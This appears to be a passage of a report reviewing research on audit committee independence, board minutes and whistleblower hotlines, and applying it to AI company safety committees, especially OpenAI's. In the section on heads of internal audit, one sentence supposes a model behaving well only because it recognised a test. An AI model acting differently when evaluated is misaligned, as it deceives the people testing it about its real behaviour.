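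After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act set its rule for audit committees, the NYSE and Nasdaq also required a majority of independent directors on the full board. Companies that already met these rules could leave their boards alone. Researchers use them to estimate what would have happened at the affected companies without the rules. With invented figures, the comparison works like this:

- Outside directors rise from 53% to 70% of the board at affected companies, and from 70% to 77% at the others. These are increases of 17 and 7 points, so the rule added 10 points.
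- Return on assets (profit as a percentage of assets) falls from 15% to 14% at affected companies, and from 15% to 12% at the others. A recession hurt both groups, but the affected companies did 2 points better.
- Dividing 2 by 10 gives 0.2 points of return for each extra point of outside directors.

Measuring the change in each group's profits removes any permanent difference between the groups, and subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the effect of the recession. The estimate is right only if profits in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule, and if the rule affected profits only through the board. Neither condition is certain. The affected companies had chosen to keep more insiders on their boards, and profits at companies that make that choice might have risen or fallen relative to the others even without the rule.

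### Where outsiders helped and where they hurt

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, tested whether the effect of outside directors depends on how hard it is for them to learn about the company, as the Harris and Raviv model implies. They found that adding outsiders improved performance where learning about the company was easy and worsened it where it was hard. The figures below come from their 2007 draft, and the published ones may differ.

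The draft compares about 1,000 companies in 2000 and 2005. The affected companies were the 36% whose audit committees had at least one non-independent member in 2000. Over the five years, the share of independent directors on their full boards rose 11 percentage points more than at the other companies, which is about one seat on a board of nine.

Nobody records how hard a director must work to understand a company, so Duchin and colleagues used stock analysts, who publish profit forecasts, as a stand-in. If many analysts follow a company, agree with one another and turn out to be nearly right, an outsider can presumably learn about it easily. The researchers ranked companies on each of these three measures and averaged the ranks. A supermarket chain would probably count as easy to learn about, and a biotech company with one unproven drug as hard.

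The table shows the draft's estimates of what happens when outside directors' share of the board rises by 10 percentage points. Tobin's Q is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets.

| Cost of information | Return on assets | Tobin's Q | Five-year stock return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +2.9 points | +19% | +88 points |
| Medium | −0.5 points (could be chance) | −6% | +9 points (could be chance) |
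| High | −3.9 points | −31% | −69 points |

The draft also reports that a one standard deviation increase in board independence raises return on assets by 1.6 percentage points at low-cost companies and lowers it by 2.2 points at high-cost ones. Together with the table, these figures imply that one standard deviation is only about 5.5 percentage points of board membership, or half a seat.

When companies were not split by information cost, the estimated effect on return on assets was close to zero. Earlier studies that found no effect of independence may therefore have averaged gains at some companies with losses at others. The same could be true of Klein's null result for the 1999 audit committee rules.

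The direction of these effects is easier to believe than their size. Replacing one director in ten is unlikely to add 88 points to a company's stock return. The estimates for switching a board from insider to outsider control are even larger. At high-cost companies, the draft's estimated loss is 305 points of stock return over five years. Affected companies in that group returned 52% on average, so the estimate implies that a typical one would have returned more than 350% if insiders had stayed in control.

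The effects were much smaller when the researchers looked at all board changes, including those that companies chose for themselves. For return on assets at companies that outsiders could easily learn about, the estimate was about one-sixth as large. Duchin and colleagues think that companies' own choices hide most of the true effect in such comparisons. Another possibility is that something else happened to the companies affected by the rule change at the same time.

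The draft also reports that in 1996, before the rules, independent directors held 62% of board seats at low-cost companies and 55% at high-cost ones. By 2005, the difference had shrunk from 7 points to 2. Some high-cost companies may have had a good reason to keep more insiders than the rules allowed. But low-cost companies seem to have gained from outsiders they had not chosen to appoint, which suggests that some managers had been protecting themselves from oversight.

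### Earnings management after the same rules

Profit is a poor measure of an audit committee's work. Chen, Cheng and Wang (2015), in *Does increased board independence reduce earnings management?*, used a similar design to study earnings management, which is closer to what the committee oversees. The sample was 1,587 companies from 2000 to 2005, according to *Enhanced board independence reduces earnings management* (2014), a summary from SMU, the university of two of the researchers. The reforms affected the companies that did not already have a majority of independent directors.

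On average, earnings management did not fall significantly more at affected companies than at others, but it did fall significantly at affected companies where information was easy to get. Chen and colleagues found similar results when they examined the independence of the audit committee itself, and when they used other measures of earnings management and of how easy information was to get.

In their summary, they mention a benefit where information was easy to get, but no harm where it was hard to get. This differs from Duchin and colleagues' result, perhaps because the two studies measure different parts of a director's job. Directors who don't understand a company can lower its profits by rejecting a good investment or approving a bad one. If they don't understand its accounts, they may just accept the managers' figures, so earnings management stays about the same.

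Two smaller pieces of evidence support this. *Regulatory Reforms on Independent Directors and Earnings Management of Listed Firms*, a study of 305 companies in Thailand from 2007 to 2011, also found no average difference in earnings management after a reform, but a significant fall at affected companies with low information costs. Zhang and Yu (2016), in *Does Board Independence Affect Audit Fees?*, used the US rules and found no significant link between greater board independence and audit fees at companies with weak information environments. The fees therefore provide no evidence that new directors at those companies wanted more auditing.

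### Were the two groups comparable?

The most serious objection to this research is that the affected companies may have differed too much from the others. Atanasov and Black (2021), in *The Trouble with Instruments*, re-examined Duchin and colleagues' study after making the two groups similar on measured characteristics. In this comparison, companies subject to the rule no longer had a significantly larger increase in independence. The last step of the invented example divided by the 10 points of outside directors that the rule added. If the true number could be zero, the division gives no usable answer.

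Atanasov and Black also found that the two groups had followed different trends before the rule changes. They conclude that the same problems affect other papers that rely on these rules. Duchin and colleagues posted comments on an early version in 2015. The final version of *The Trouble with Instruments* cites those comments but still calls the method unusable in this case.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also made companies assess and report on their financial controls. Both groups had to comply, so the requirement distorts the comparison only if compliance cost one group more. That is plausible, because a company that had kept an insider on its audit committee may have had weaker controls to repair. If the repairs cost most at companies that were hard to understand, they could account for part of the loss that the draft attributes to outside directors.

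The period may also have affected the results. Internet and telecoms shares collapsed between 2000 and 2002, and many of those companies were hard for analysts to forecast. The draft adjusts for companies' board size, debt, age and market value, but not for their industry.

The results are therefore weaker evidence of cause than the design first suggests. They still deserve some weight because theorists had predicted the pattern, and it also appears for earnings management and in another country. Atanasov and Black themselves argued in 2015 that an imperfect study of this kind is often more convincing than the alternatives. It is reasonable to think outsiders do more good when they can easily learn about the company. The claim that they do serious damage when learning about it is hard rests mainly on one disputed study.

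### Whether companies become easier to understand

Duchin and colleagues treat how hard it is to get information about a company as fixed, but it might get easier if independent directors demand more information or managers provide more to attract them. Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, tested this using the NYSE and Nasdaq rule that a majority of directors must be independent. The figures here are from their August 2013 draft. At the 543 companies that did not meet the rule in 2000, the average share of independent directors rose from 40% to 58% by 2004. At the 1,396 companies that already met it, the share barely changed, from 72% to 74%.

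Their main measure comes from share trading. Dealers buy shares for slightly less than they sell them for, partly to protect themselves against customers who know more about the company. The part of the gap that covers this risk is larger when some investors know much more than others. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that this part shrank by about 6% in response to the typical 18-point increase in independent directors. Managers also published profit forecasts more often, and more analysts followed the companies. The quality of accruals did not change significantly, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding of no average effect on earnings management.

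To check whether other reforms caused the change, Armstrong and colleagues studied companies with a controlling shareholder. The exchanges exempted these companies from the majority rule, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act still applied to them. The researchers matched 328 of them with similar companies that were not exempt. The non-exempt companies increased their independence more, and their information gap shrank more. If the Act alone had caused the change, the two groups should have changed by about the same amount. The result makes it less likely that other reforms explain the gain in transparency, though companies with a controlling shareholder are never quite like those without one.

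A 6% improvement is too small to turn a company that is hard to understand into one that is easy to understand. In Duchin and colleagues' draft, fewer than 2% of companies moved between those two categories from 2000 to 2005. The studies are therefore compatible. Adding independent directors seems to make a company somewhat easier to understand, but usually not enough to change its category.

Armstrong and colleagues found a different result for managers' forecasts at companies whose managers were probably well protected from the board, either because insiders owned a lot of shares or because many independent directors had joined under the current chief executive. At these companies, forecasts became less precise after the rule and, to some extent, less frequent. The other measures of transparency showed no such difference. The forecast result fits Adams and Ferreira's prediction that a chief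 executive who expects tougher monitoring may share less.

The information gap also narrowed more at companies that complied by enlarging their boards than at those that shrank them. In the draft's sample, 308 of the affected companies enlarged their boards, adding two independent directors on average and removing few insiders. Another 145 shrank theirs, adding one independent director and removing three insiders or grey directors. The departing insiders may have taken useful knowledge with them, although companies that chose to shrink their boards may have differed in other ways. The gap also narrowed more at companies that had to make both their boards and their audit committees more independent. Those companies paid their auditors more too, perhaps because the new members wanted more checking.

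### What investors know and what directors know

Analyst forecasts are only a rough guide to how much directors can find out. All these studies measure information that investors and analysts have, but directors also receive internal budgets and can question staff. A company that analysts can't predict might still keep its board very well informed, and another might publish more forecasts while its managers tell directors less.

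Armstrong and colleagues explain why public and private information may be connected. Managers can keep damaging facts from directors, but public statements are harder to distort because regulators, auditors and analysts examine them, and false ones can lead to lawsuits. A public profit forecast also makes the private budget behind it more credible. When many analysts follow a company, its directors can compare what managers tell them with what outsiders have found, which is harder to do at an obscure company.

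This argument is convincing for financial accounts, where several groups of outsiders are paid to look for errors. It is weaker for information that companies never publish, because directors then depend almost entirely on what managers and staff show them. No study of the 2002 and 2003 rules measured what directors were shown.

### Committees that meet without insiders

The rules also changed where directors do their work. In *Death by committee?*, Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2021) used data on US boards from 1996 to 2010 and found that meetings of committees made up entirely of outside directors rose from 25% of all director meetings to 45%. In their summary of the paper, they estimate that the share of outside directors' work done in committees rose from about 40% to about 60%, while the share for inside directors fell from about 35% to 23%. The two groups therefore spent less of their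 time meeting together.

Researchers distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who sits on a committee has a vote and some reason to share what they know. A manager who only presents to the committee can still influence its decision by choosing what to present. Moving formal authority to a committee of outsiders may therefore give managers a reason to withhold information.

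Adams and colleagues tested whether outside directors knew less by looking at what happened when these directors bought shares in their own companies. Investors usually treat such a purchase as good news because a director should know more than they do. At companies where more of the board's meetings took place in outsider-only committees, share prices reacted less favourably to these purchases, and the purchases turned out to be worse investments. This suggests that the directors knew less about their companies and that investors realised it.

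Decisions seem to have suffered as well. When the share of meetings held in outsider-only committees was one standard deviation higher, the stock market's reaction to the company's acquisitions was 0.72 percentage points worse. Adams and colleagues also estimate that the shift to these committees around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was associated with a 2.5% fall in Tobin's Q. The estimated fall is 0.45% when they measure the shift by the committees' stated responsibilities instead of their meetings.

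Companies partly choose how much work to give committees, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a clean rule change would provide. Troubled companies might hold more committee meetings. An early version of the paper, *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* (Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, 2015), found that boards met more after poor stock returns. But the share of work done in committees was not linked to returns, which makes trouble a less likely explanation for the results.

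The researchers suggest that regulators may have to accept companies being worth somewhat less in exchange for fewer corporate failures. They don't conclude that independent committees are a mistake. For a safety committee, that exchange may be worth making. The more specific danger is that its members learn about a model's test results while the rest of the board does not. If the chief executive then asks the full board to overrule a delay, the other directors will rely mostly on the chief executive's account.

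### Which kind of company a frontier AI developer resembles

When its safety committee has to decide whether to release a model, a frontier AI company is much more like a company that is hard for outsiders to learn about than one that is easy. The closest equivalent of a stock analyst is an independent tester who studies a model and predicts how it will behave. Few such testers have access to the model before launch, and those who do may have little time with it. Many users and researchers can examine the model once it launches, but the committee has to make its most important decision before then, when outside information is scarcest.

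The other two measures, forecast error and disagreement, support the same conclusion. Test results don't reliably predict what a model will do once millions of people use it, and experts disagree widely about how dangerous a given ability is. Analysts find out every three months whether their forecasts were right, whereas a rare but serious danger may not show up for years. Accounting rules also let directors compare companies. But AI companies use different tests and thresholds, so a committee member who understands one company's results may still struggle to interpret another's.

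Duchin and colleagues' distinction, though, is about how hard it is for outside directors to learn about a company, and a company can share information with its directors while keeping it from the public. An AI company could let committee members read complete test records and talk to the people who ran the tests. Investors would still know little about its unreleased models, but the committee could learn about them much more easily. Expert members would find it easier still because they could read the records without help.

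The studies of earnings management suggest that adding formally independent members to a safety committee would change little if those members lacked that kind of access. Armstrong and colleagues' results give some reason to hope that the new members would obtain more information over time, but less reason if a powerful chief executive had chosen most of them.

It is harder to say whether uninformed outsiders would make an AI company less safe. The harm Duchin and colleagues found was lost profit. A safety committee that delays a dangerous model may also reduce profit, so a fall in return on assets would not show that the committee had failed. It fails if it delays sound models and approves defective ones because it can't tell them apart, and none of these studies measured such mistakes.

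## Interviews and minutes: what committees are told and how often they say no

Company filings show who sits on a committee, but not what managers tell its members or how often they say no. To find out, researchers have interviewed directors and auditors, read meeting minutes and sent invented questions to company hotlines. Most of these studies are small, and many depend on people who agreed to talk or companies that agreed to open their files. They are still the most direct evidence on whether bad news reaches a committee.

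### What members and auditors report

Beasley and colleagues (2009), in *The Audit Committee Oversight Process*, interviewed 42 members of US audit committees about six areas of their work and compared the answers with two theories. Under agency theory, committees exist to monitor managers. Under institutional theory, companies often adopt structures like committees to look respectable, so much of what committees do may be ceremony. The interviews contained evidence of both real monitoring and ceremony in all six areas. Many members tried to monitor effectively and to avoid joining committees that existed for show. Answers differed noticeably between members with and without accounting expertise, and between those who joined before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

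Members may not be good judges of their own committees. Gendron and Bédard (2006), in *On the constitution of audit committee effectiveness*, treat effectiveness as something the people involved come to believe in, and ask how that belief develops. A member can easily see that the papers arrived on time, the managers answered every question and the auditor seemed satisfied, but all of that could be true even if the finance chief left out the worst fact.

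Directors and auditors also give different accounts. In *The effectiveness of SOX regulation*, Cohen, Hayes and colleagues interviewed 22 experienced US directors, who credited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with improving how audit committees monitor. Before the Act, Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed 36 auditors for *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process* (2002). The auditors saw managers as the main influence on how a company was governed, and several described audit committees as typically ineffective and lacking power.

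The same researchers repeated the interviews in 2006 with 30 managers and partners from three of the four largest accounting firms. In *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010), Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright report that auditors now found committees much more active, expert and powerful. Committees met more than six times a year on average, up from two or three in 2000. But they often stayed passive when auditors and company management disagreed about the accounts. The two often tried to settle these disputes before the committee heard about them, and about half of the auditors said discussions with the committee didn't help resolve them. Many also said management still largely decided which audit firm to hire or dismiss, although the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives that decision to the committee.

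Nearly two decades later, little had changed in these two respects. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes a follow-up study of 21 audit partners who averaged almost 27 years' experience. The partners praised committees' diligence and technical ability, but said that managers usually settle contentious issues with the auditor before the committee sees them, and that managers often have the most influence in practice over the auditor's appointment.

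Auditors aren't neutral sources either. An auditor who prefers to settle disputes quietly with managers may find it convenient to call the committee passive. But auditors who admit that managers control their appointment cast doubt on their own independence, and directors who admit that some of their committee's work is ceremonial also make themselves look bad. These admissions are therefore more believable than praise for the Act from directors whose work it was supposed to improve.

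The same thing could happen at an AI company. Suppose the testing team wants to delay a model by two months, the head of product wants to launch it now, and they agree on a new filter and a two-week delay. That may be a sensible compromise, but if the safety committee receives only the agreed recommendation, its members won't know that the testers first asked for two months and can't judge whether they gave up too much.

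### The minutes of eleven companies

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, read the minutes of 11 Israeli companies. The details here come from their 2011 draft. The government owned nine of the companies outright and about half of each of the other two. The minutes covered one year at each company between 2007 and 2009, and recorded what everyone said at 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. The chief executives could not be directors of their own companies, but they attended virtually every board and committee meeting.

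Schwartz-Ziv classified 2,459 decisions and updates by what the directors did. The table shows averages across the 11 companies.

| What happened | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Directors voted against the chief executive's proposal | 0.9% |
| Directors accepted only part of the proposal | 1.5% |
| Directors asked for more information or an update | 8% |
| Directors made small changes to the proposal | 4.7% |
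| Directors took an active part in working out what to do | 3.4% |
| Managers offered more than one option | 1% |

About 2.5% of decisions were full or partial refusals. The draft gives the number of decisions as 1,422 in one place and 1,037 in another, so there were probably between 25 and 36 refusals. But in 63% of meetings, directors refused a proposal, changed one or asked for information.

Directors refused even less often on business matters (1%) than on personnel and benefits (4.5%), so the many decisions that were formalities, such as approving the minutes of the last meeting, don't explain the low rate of refusal. At one company, the chief executive chose a new strategic partner and told the board afterwards. The board voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. A safety committee would be in much the same position if managers announced a launch date and then asked it to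 approve the safety report.

Directors asked the most questions and made the most changes on audit matters, purchasing, and personnel and benefits. One board spent two meetings on who should get a company car, compared the policy with those of other companies, and wrote a new one. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach see this pattern as a sign that boards mainly supervise the company rather than run it. Another possible reason is that outside directors often lack the knowledge to judge a strategic partner but need no special knowledge to form a view on company cars.

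The minutes also support the auditors' complaint that boards avoid settling disputes. At one company, people inside and outside the business disagreed about assumptions that would dramatically change its financial reports, and they asked the board to choose between two sets. The directors refused and told them to agree on one. The directors chose only after several months, when they had no alternative.

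Each extra director at a meeting was associated with a 20% higher likelihood that directors would disagree with the chief executive and a 28% higher likelihood of a split vote. This may be because a larger group is more likely to include someone willing to object, or because more directors attend when they expect an argument.

It is unclear how well these results apply elsewhere. Ministers appointed the directors, who earned $185 to $350 per meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. But they also note that interview studies of large listed companies describe a similar reluctance to confront the chief executive. The 11 companies, from a group of 34, shared their minutes voluntarily, and a company with an embarrassing record would have had a reason to decline.

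### Why refusals are rare

If a board approves 39 of 40 proposals, it may be approving them without real scrutiny, or managers may take the board so seriously that they drop or repair weak proposals before the meeting.

In the earlier release example, a test flags 170 of 1,000 models. If managers know that the committee would delay every flagged model, they may hold those models back themselves and submit only the other 830. The committee then refuses nothing, and the loss is 5.4 per model, the same as if it had ordered the delays. If managers hide every flag and submit all 1,000 models, the committee also refuses nothing, but the loss is 10 per model.

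A count of votes can miss directors' objections, as two budget disputes in the Israeli minutes show. In both, the board thought the chief executive's proposed budget was much too large. One board demanded a new budget with large cuts, which counted as a refusal. At the other company, the chief executive replied that the board's interference came close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the original budget despite their objection.

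An approval can also follow scrutiny. Two other boards considered expensive early retirement plans. One approved its plan almost immediately, after the chief executive gave a single figure for the cost without explaining the assumptions behind it. The other received detailed costs but also wanted to know which employees would qualify and what kinds of staff would replace them. It approved the plan at its next meeting, after getting the answers, so it had in effect delayed the decision until managers met a condition. Counting only the launches that OpenAI's committee has formally delayed could leave out this kind of influence.

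Requests for information are therefore a better sign of an active board than refusals. The share of items on which directors requested information ranged from 1% at one company to 21% at another. But a board may ask more questions because its members are diligent or because managers give it poor papers. The minutes also don't show how often directors got what they asked for, since managers often supplied it outside the meeting.

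Split votes are also a poor measure of disagreement. Directors often disagreed during discussion, but in many cases the minority then voted with the majority, and only about 3% of votes were split. Someone who read only a safety committee's votes could easily miss that two of its five members had argued for a delay.

### Auditors and advisers as sources of bad news

At another of the Israeli companies, the operating figures became so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. After many months, the directors agreed among themselves that the company needed a new chief executive. Some of them made this clear to the chief executive, who found another job. The public announcement thanked the chief executive for a significant contribution.

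An audit committee meets privately with outside and internal auditors and has its own advisers and complaints procedure, all meant to bring out facts like these. But in a survey described by NC State's ERM Initiative, members were least confident about overseeing information technology, fraud and the company's most significant risks, and thought they received poor information on these subjects. They were more confident about traditional accounting matters. AI safety resembles the subjects they were least confident about.

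A private meeting with the outside auditor may not reveal a disagreement that the auditor and managers have already settled, because the auditor can truthfully tell the committee that none remains. The rule that auditors must report any alternative accounting treatments they discussed with managers should help, because it covers settled disputes as well as open ones. Audit partners in the American Accounting Association's summary also described more frequent informal contact with committee chairs between meetings. This lets the auditor mention a problem early, though perhaps only to the chair.

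Internal auditors know more about daily operations than the outside auditor does, but they work for the company. The head of internal audit formally reports to the audit committee, and is usually the only manager besides the chief executive with a direct reporting line to the board. Cunningham, Hayne and colleagues (2023) interviewed 29 heads of internal audit at US listed companies for *The Evaluation of Corporate Governance* and found that internal auditors almost always raise a problem with managers before they raise it with the board.

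This lets managers legitimately correct mistakes in the auditors' facts, but it also lets them filter the message. The heads of internal audit presented themselves as comfortable taking problems to the board, but they also described boards that didn't welcome criticism, difficulty raising subjective concerns, and fear of retribution. Some relied on a strong relationship with the committee's chair, or kept strictly to facts and set procedures. Their professional institute helped recruit the interviewees, and people who volunteer to discuss their work with researchers may be more confident than their colleagues, so the interviews may understate the problem.

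This relationship has been studied less than its importance deserves. Malik notes that studies after 2002 focused on outside auditors, perhaps because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did too.

The head of safety testing at an AI company is in a similar position to the head of internal audit. A formal reporting line to the safety committee won't achieve much if the head of testing always has to clear the results with the chief executive first. The head of testing's concerns are also likely to be subjective, such as a suspicion that a model behaved well only because it recognised the test, and internal auditors found subjective concerns hard to raise.

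There is much less evidence on committees' own advisers. The right to hire them is valuable in principle, but the interview studies give little sign of how often committees use it. Audit partners report that committees often rely on the outside auditor to teach them about cybersecurity because their own members know too little. That is cheaper than hiring a specialist, but the committee then depends on the same firm for its education and for the audit it is supposed to oversee. Advisers also can't help directors who don't want to choose, like those who sent back the two sets of accounting assumptions.

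### Do hotlines work?

Employees often know about misconduct before anyone else. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) cites research showing that employees detect and report it more often than auditors, analysts or journalists do. In another study it cites, frauds revealed by tips had lasted a median of 17 months, compared with 24 months for those found by outside auditors.

To test whether hotlines work, Soltes (2018 draft) sent four invented questions to nearly 250 large US companies. The questions concerned manipulated accounts, a bribe, harassment and discrimination. Each described possible misconduct and asked what to do, to give the company a reason to reply. Soltes used web forms or email instead of the phone because the staff who answered calls wrote down the same story in very different ways. One phone line also cut off twice, after 11 and 13 minutes.

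About a fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that didn't work or a link to the wrong web page. But roughly 90% replied within two weeks, so most hotlines do function. The sample came from the S&P 500 and an index of 400 medium-sized companies, and smaller companies with fewer compliance staff may do worse.

According to the draft, 13% of companies also explicitly discouraged anonymous reports. This was more common at companies that had recently broken regulations or had characteristics associated with weak financial controls. These companies may discourage anonymous reports because they get more frivolous complaints, but their employees also have the most reason to hide their names.

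A reply doesn't mean that anyone investigated. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home security company, who found that the hotline had received more than seven calls over two years about a scheme to steal from the company. ADT lost more than $100,000, and might have lost only $7,000 if somebody had followed up on the first call. According to the published paper, 83% of people who took allegations to the SEC's hotline had already raised them inside their companies. People whose employers fixed the problem had less reason to go to the SEC, so this figure doesn't show that internal reporting usually fails.

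The test shows that most large companies answer their employees, but a reply doesn't mean that the audit committee heard about the problem. Companies usually send each report to the department best able to handle it, such as legal, human resources or internal audit.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied data on nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX, the largest provider of hotline systems. Companies whose employees made more reports later had fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. This suggests that a large number of reports doesn't mainly reflect a large number of problems, and may instead mean that employees trust the system enough to use it.

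*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch's summary of an earlier draft on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that companies one standard deviation higher in hotline use had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Companies with larger abnormal accruals used their hotlines less, as did those whose managers were better protected from shareholders. More internal reports were not associated with more reports to regulators, so employees don't seem to have been using the hotline as a first step towards reporting outside the company.

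These figures don't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because a well-run company may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. NAVEX sells hotline systems, so it benefits from the finding, although the researchers' interpretation is reasonable. The safer conclusion is that a high number of reports is not by itself a bad sign.

A very low number of hotline reports may be a warning sign. In an article for NAVEX, Welch and Stubben describe executives whose stated goal was to have no reports at all. A company can easily achieve this by not telling employees about the hotline or by making them uncomfortable using it. The article also cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

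The total number of reports can also mislead because few of them concern accounting, the subject for which the law requires a hotline. In the NAVEX data, about 55% of reports concerned human resources and only 0.7% concerned accounting, which is fewer than 14 accounting reports per company over the whole period. An AI company that added model safety to its general hotline might receive hundreds of complaints about managers and two about a dangerous test result. For the safety committee to learn anything from those two reports, they would have to go directly to its members rather than through the managers who want to launch the model.

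## AI safety committees: their powers on paper and their record

Most AI companies' published safety policies give directors little or no say over whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI is the main exception, and its safety committee is the source of most public evidence on how such committees work in practice.

### What twelve companies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review from the risk management group SaferAI, covers twelve companies' policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. It scores each policy, known as a safety framework, from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria, many borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores were low, from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere.

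Only three companies scored above 10% for having a board committee that oversees risk. The table shows those three and four other large developers.

| Company | Board committee oversees risk | Oversight body outside the board | Internal audit | All governance criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% | 49% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 0% | 50% | 25% |
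| xAI | 10% or less | 0% | 10% | 16% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | 12% |

OpenAI scored 90% because its framework lets the Safety and Security Committee review managers' decisions and demand reports, and lets the board reverse a decision. Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves final decisions to its board or a risk management committee. Anthropic's board approves the company's framework and receives reports on what each model can do and how well the safeguards work, but it has no designated risk committee.

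Anthropic has an oversight body outside the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. On paper, the company consults the Trust on changes to the framework and shows it deployment decisions, with the supporting evidence, before acting on them. The Trust also elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, which gives it influence over the people who oversee the chief executive. But the framework leaves approval of a launch to executives, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the Trust has no release authority of its own.

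The other four developers leave these decisions mostly to managers. Microsoft delegates them to senior executives, though its internal auditors may review how the framework operates. Meta mentions a leadership team. Google DeepMind's previous framework named three internal councils, but the current one refers only to an "appropriate governance function". xAI scored 10% for how clearly it explains launch decisions. In 2025, it changed "would" to "may" throughout its promises about outside testing and reporting.

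As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, these scores measure what companies have written down rather than what they do. A company with strict internal controls but a vague public document would score badly. The scores also become outdated quickly. Anthropic replaced its framework during the review and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, though it explained its reasons at length.

OpenAI's scores together are more informative than the 90% alone. Its framework gives a board committee real power over managers but scores 0% for internal audit, so it doesn't commit OpenAI to giving the committee internal auditors who would report problems to it.

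### From advisory group to release authority

The OpenAI committee started out much weaker. According to OpenAI (2024), the board formed it in May 2024 with four directors: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five senior technical employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security, also joined. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first job was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards.

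No listed US company could have put its chief executive on its audit committee. One advantage of having employees on the safety committee was that they knew how the company tested its models.

In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become independent. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, who runs Quora, Nakasone, and Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman and the five employees were no longer listed as members. The committee could now, "along with the full board", delay a release until managers had dealt with its safety concerns. It would also approve the framework that sets the criteria for a launch.

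The change made the committee more independent but somewhat less expert, and perhaps less informed. Kolter was the only machine learning researcher among the four members, so the committee risked depending on one expert. Company leaders, who usually want to launch, give the committee its main briefings on test results. OpenAI also promised regular contact with the safety and security teams, which could give members a second source. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't mention private sessions without managers, which NYSE rules require for audit committees.

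### What OpenAI promised two states

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits but has a public mission in its charter. The OpenAI nonprofit kept control through a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors. California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets in the state, agreed not to object in exchange for commitments set out in a memorandum that both signed (California Attorney General, 2025).

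| Paragraph | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. | What the mission requires in a particular case |
| 9 | The committee belongs to the nonprofit. A contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. | What the contract counts as a safety or security action |
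| 10 | The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but may attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors get. | Whether other members can attend or see the same papers |
| 11 | The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. | Who can remove a member, and for what reason |
| 13 | The company must give the nonprofit the staff, research access and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. | How much of this goes to the committee |
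| 14 | Within a year, a second nonprofit director, besides the chair, must stay off the company's board. | Whether that director sits on the committee |

Paragraph 11 gives the committee much more direct power than an audit committee, which can only decline to recommend the accounts. It also helps in borderline cases, where the experiments suggest that committee members who are friends or shareholders of the company are most likely to give in to managers. Under paragraph 11, managers can't argue that the committee must allow a release once the model has passed its tests.

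The memorandum also makes this power hard to withdraw quietly. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority and promptly send the attorney general the contract and any important amendments. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. This gives OpenAI's committee some of the legal protection that audit committees get from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

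The memorandum does less to protect the committee's members. It does not stop the nonprofit's board from replacing a member who keeps delaying launches, so a chief executive with allies on that board could have such members replaced without changing the committee's powers.

The chair's right to attend meetings lets one member hear about a planned launch early. But if managers don't tell the company's board about a bad test result, the chair won't learn of it this way either. The memorandum also leaves out several things that federal law gives audit committees: an outside examiner that the committee alone can hire and dismiss, a confidential channel for employees' complaints, and a budget that the committee sets for itself. The nonprofit's board could get some of these by asking for them under paragraph 13.

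The duty to consider only the mission is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because a director could sincerely believe that launching early serves the mission by raising the value of the nonprofit's stake in the company. The nonprofit plans to spend money from that stake on causes such as curing diseases. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, values the stake at close to $200 billion.

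Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, negotiated similar terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity". Delaware's terms also let the committee halt a release that the thresholds would allow. With two states involved, a political change in one is less likely to end all supervision, but both must learn of a violation before they can act. In California, the company's senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general every quarter, and members of a different nonprofit committee must be available twice a year, but the memorandum doesn't require meetings with the Safety and Security Committee.

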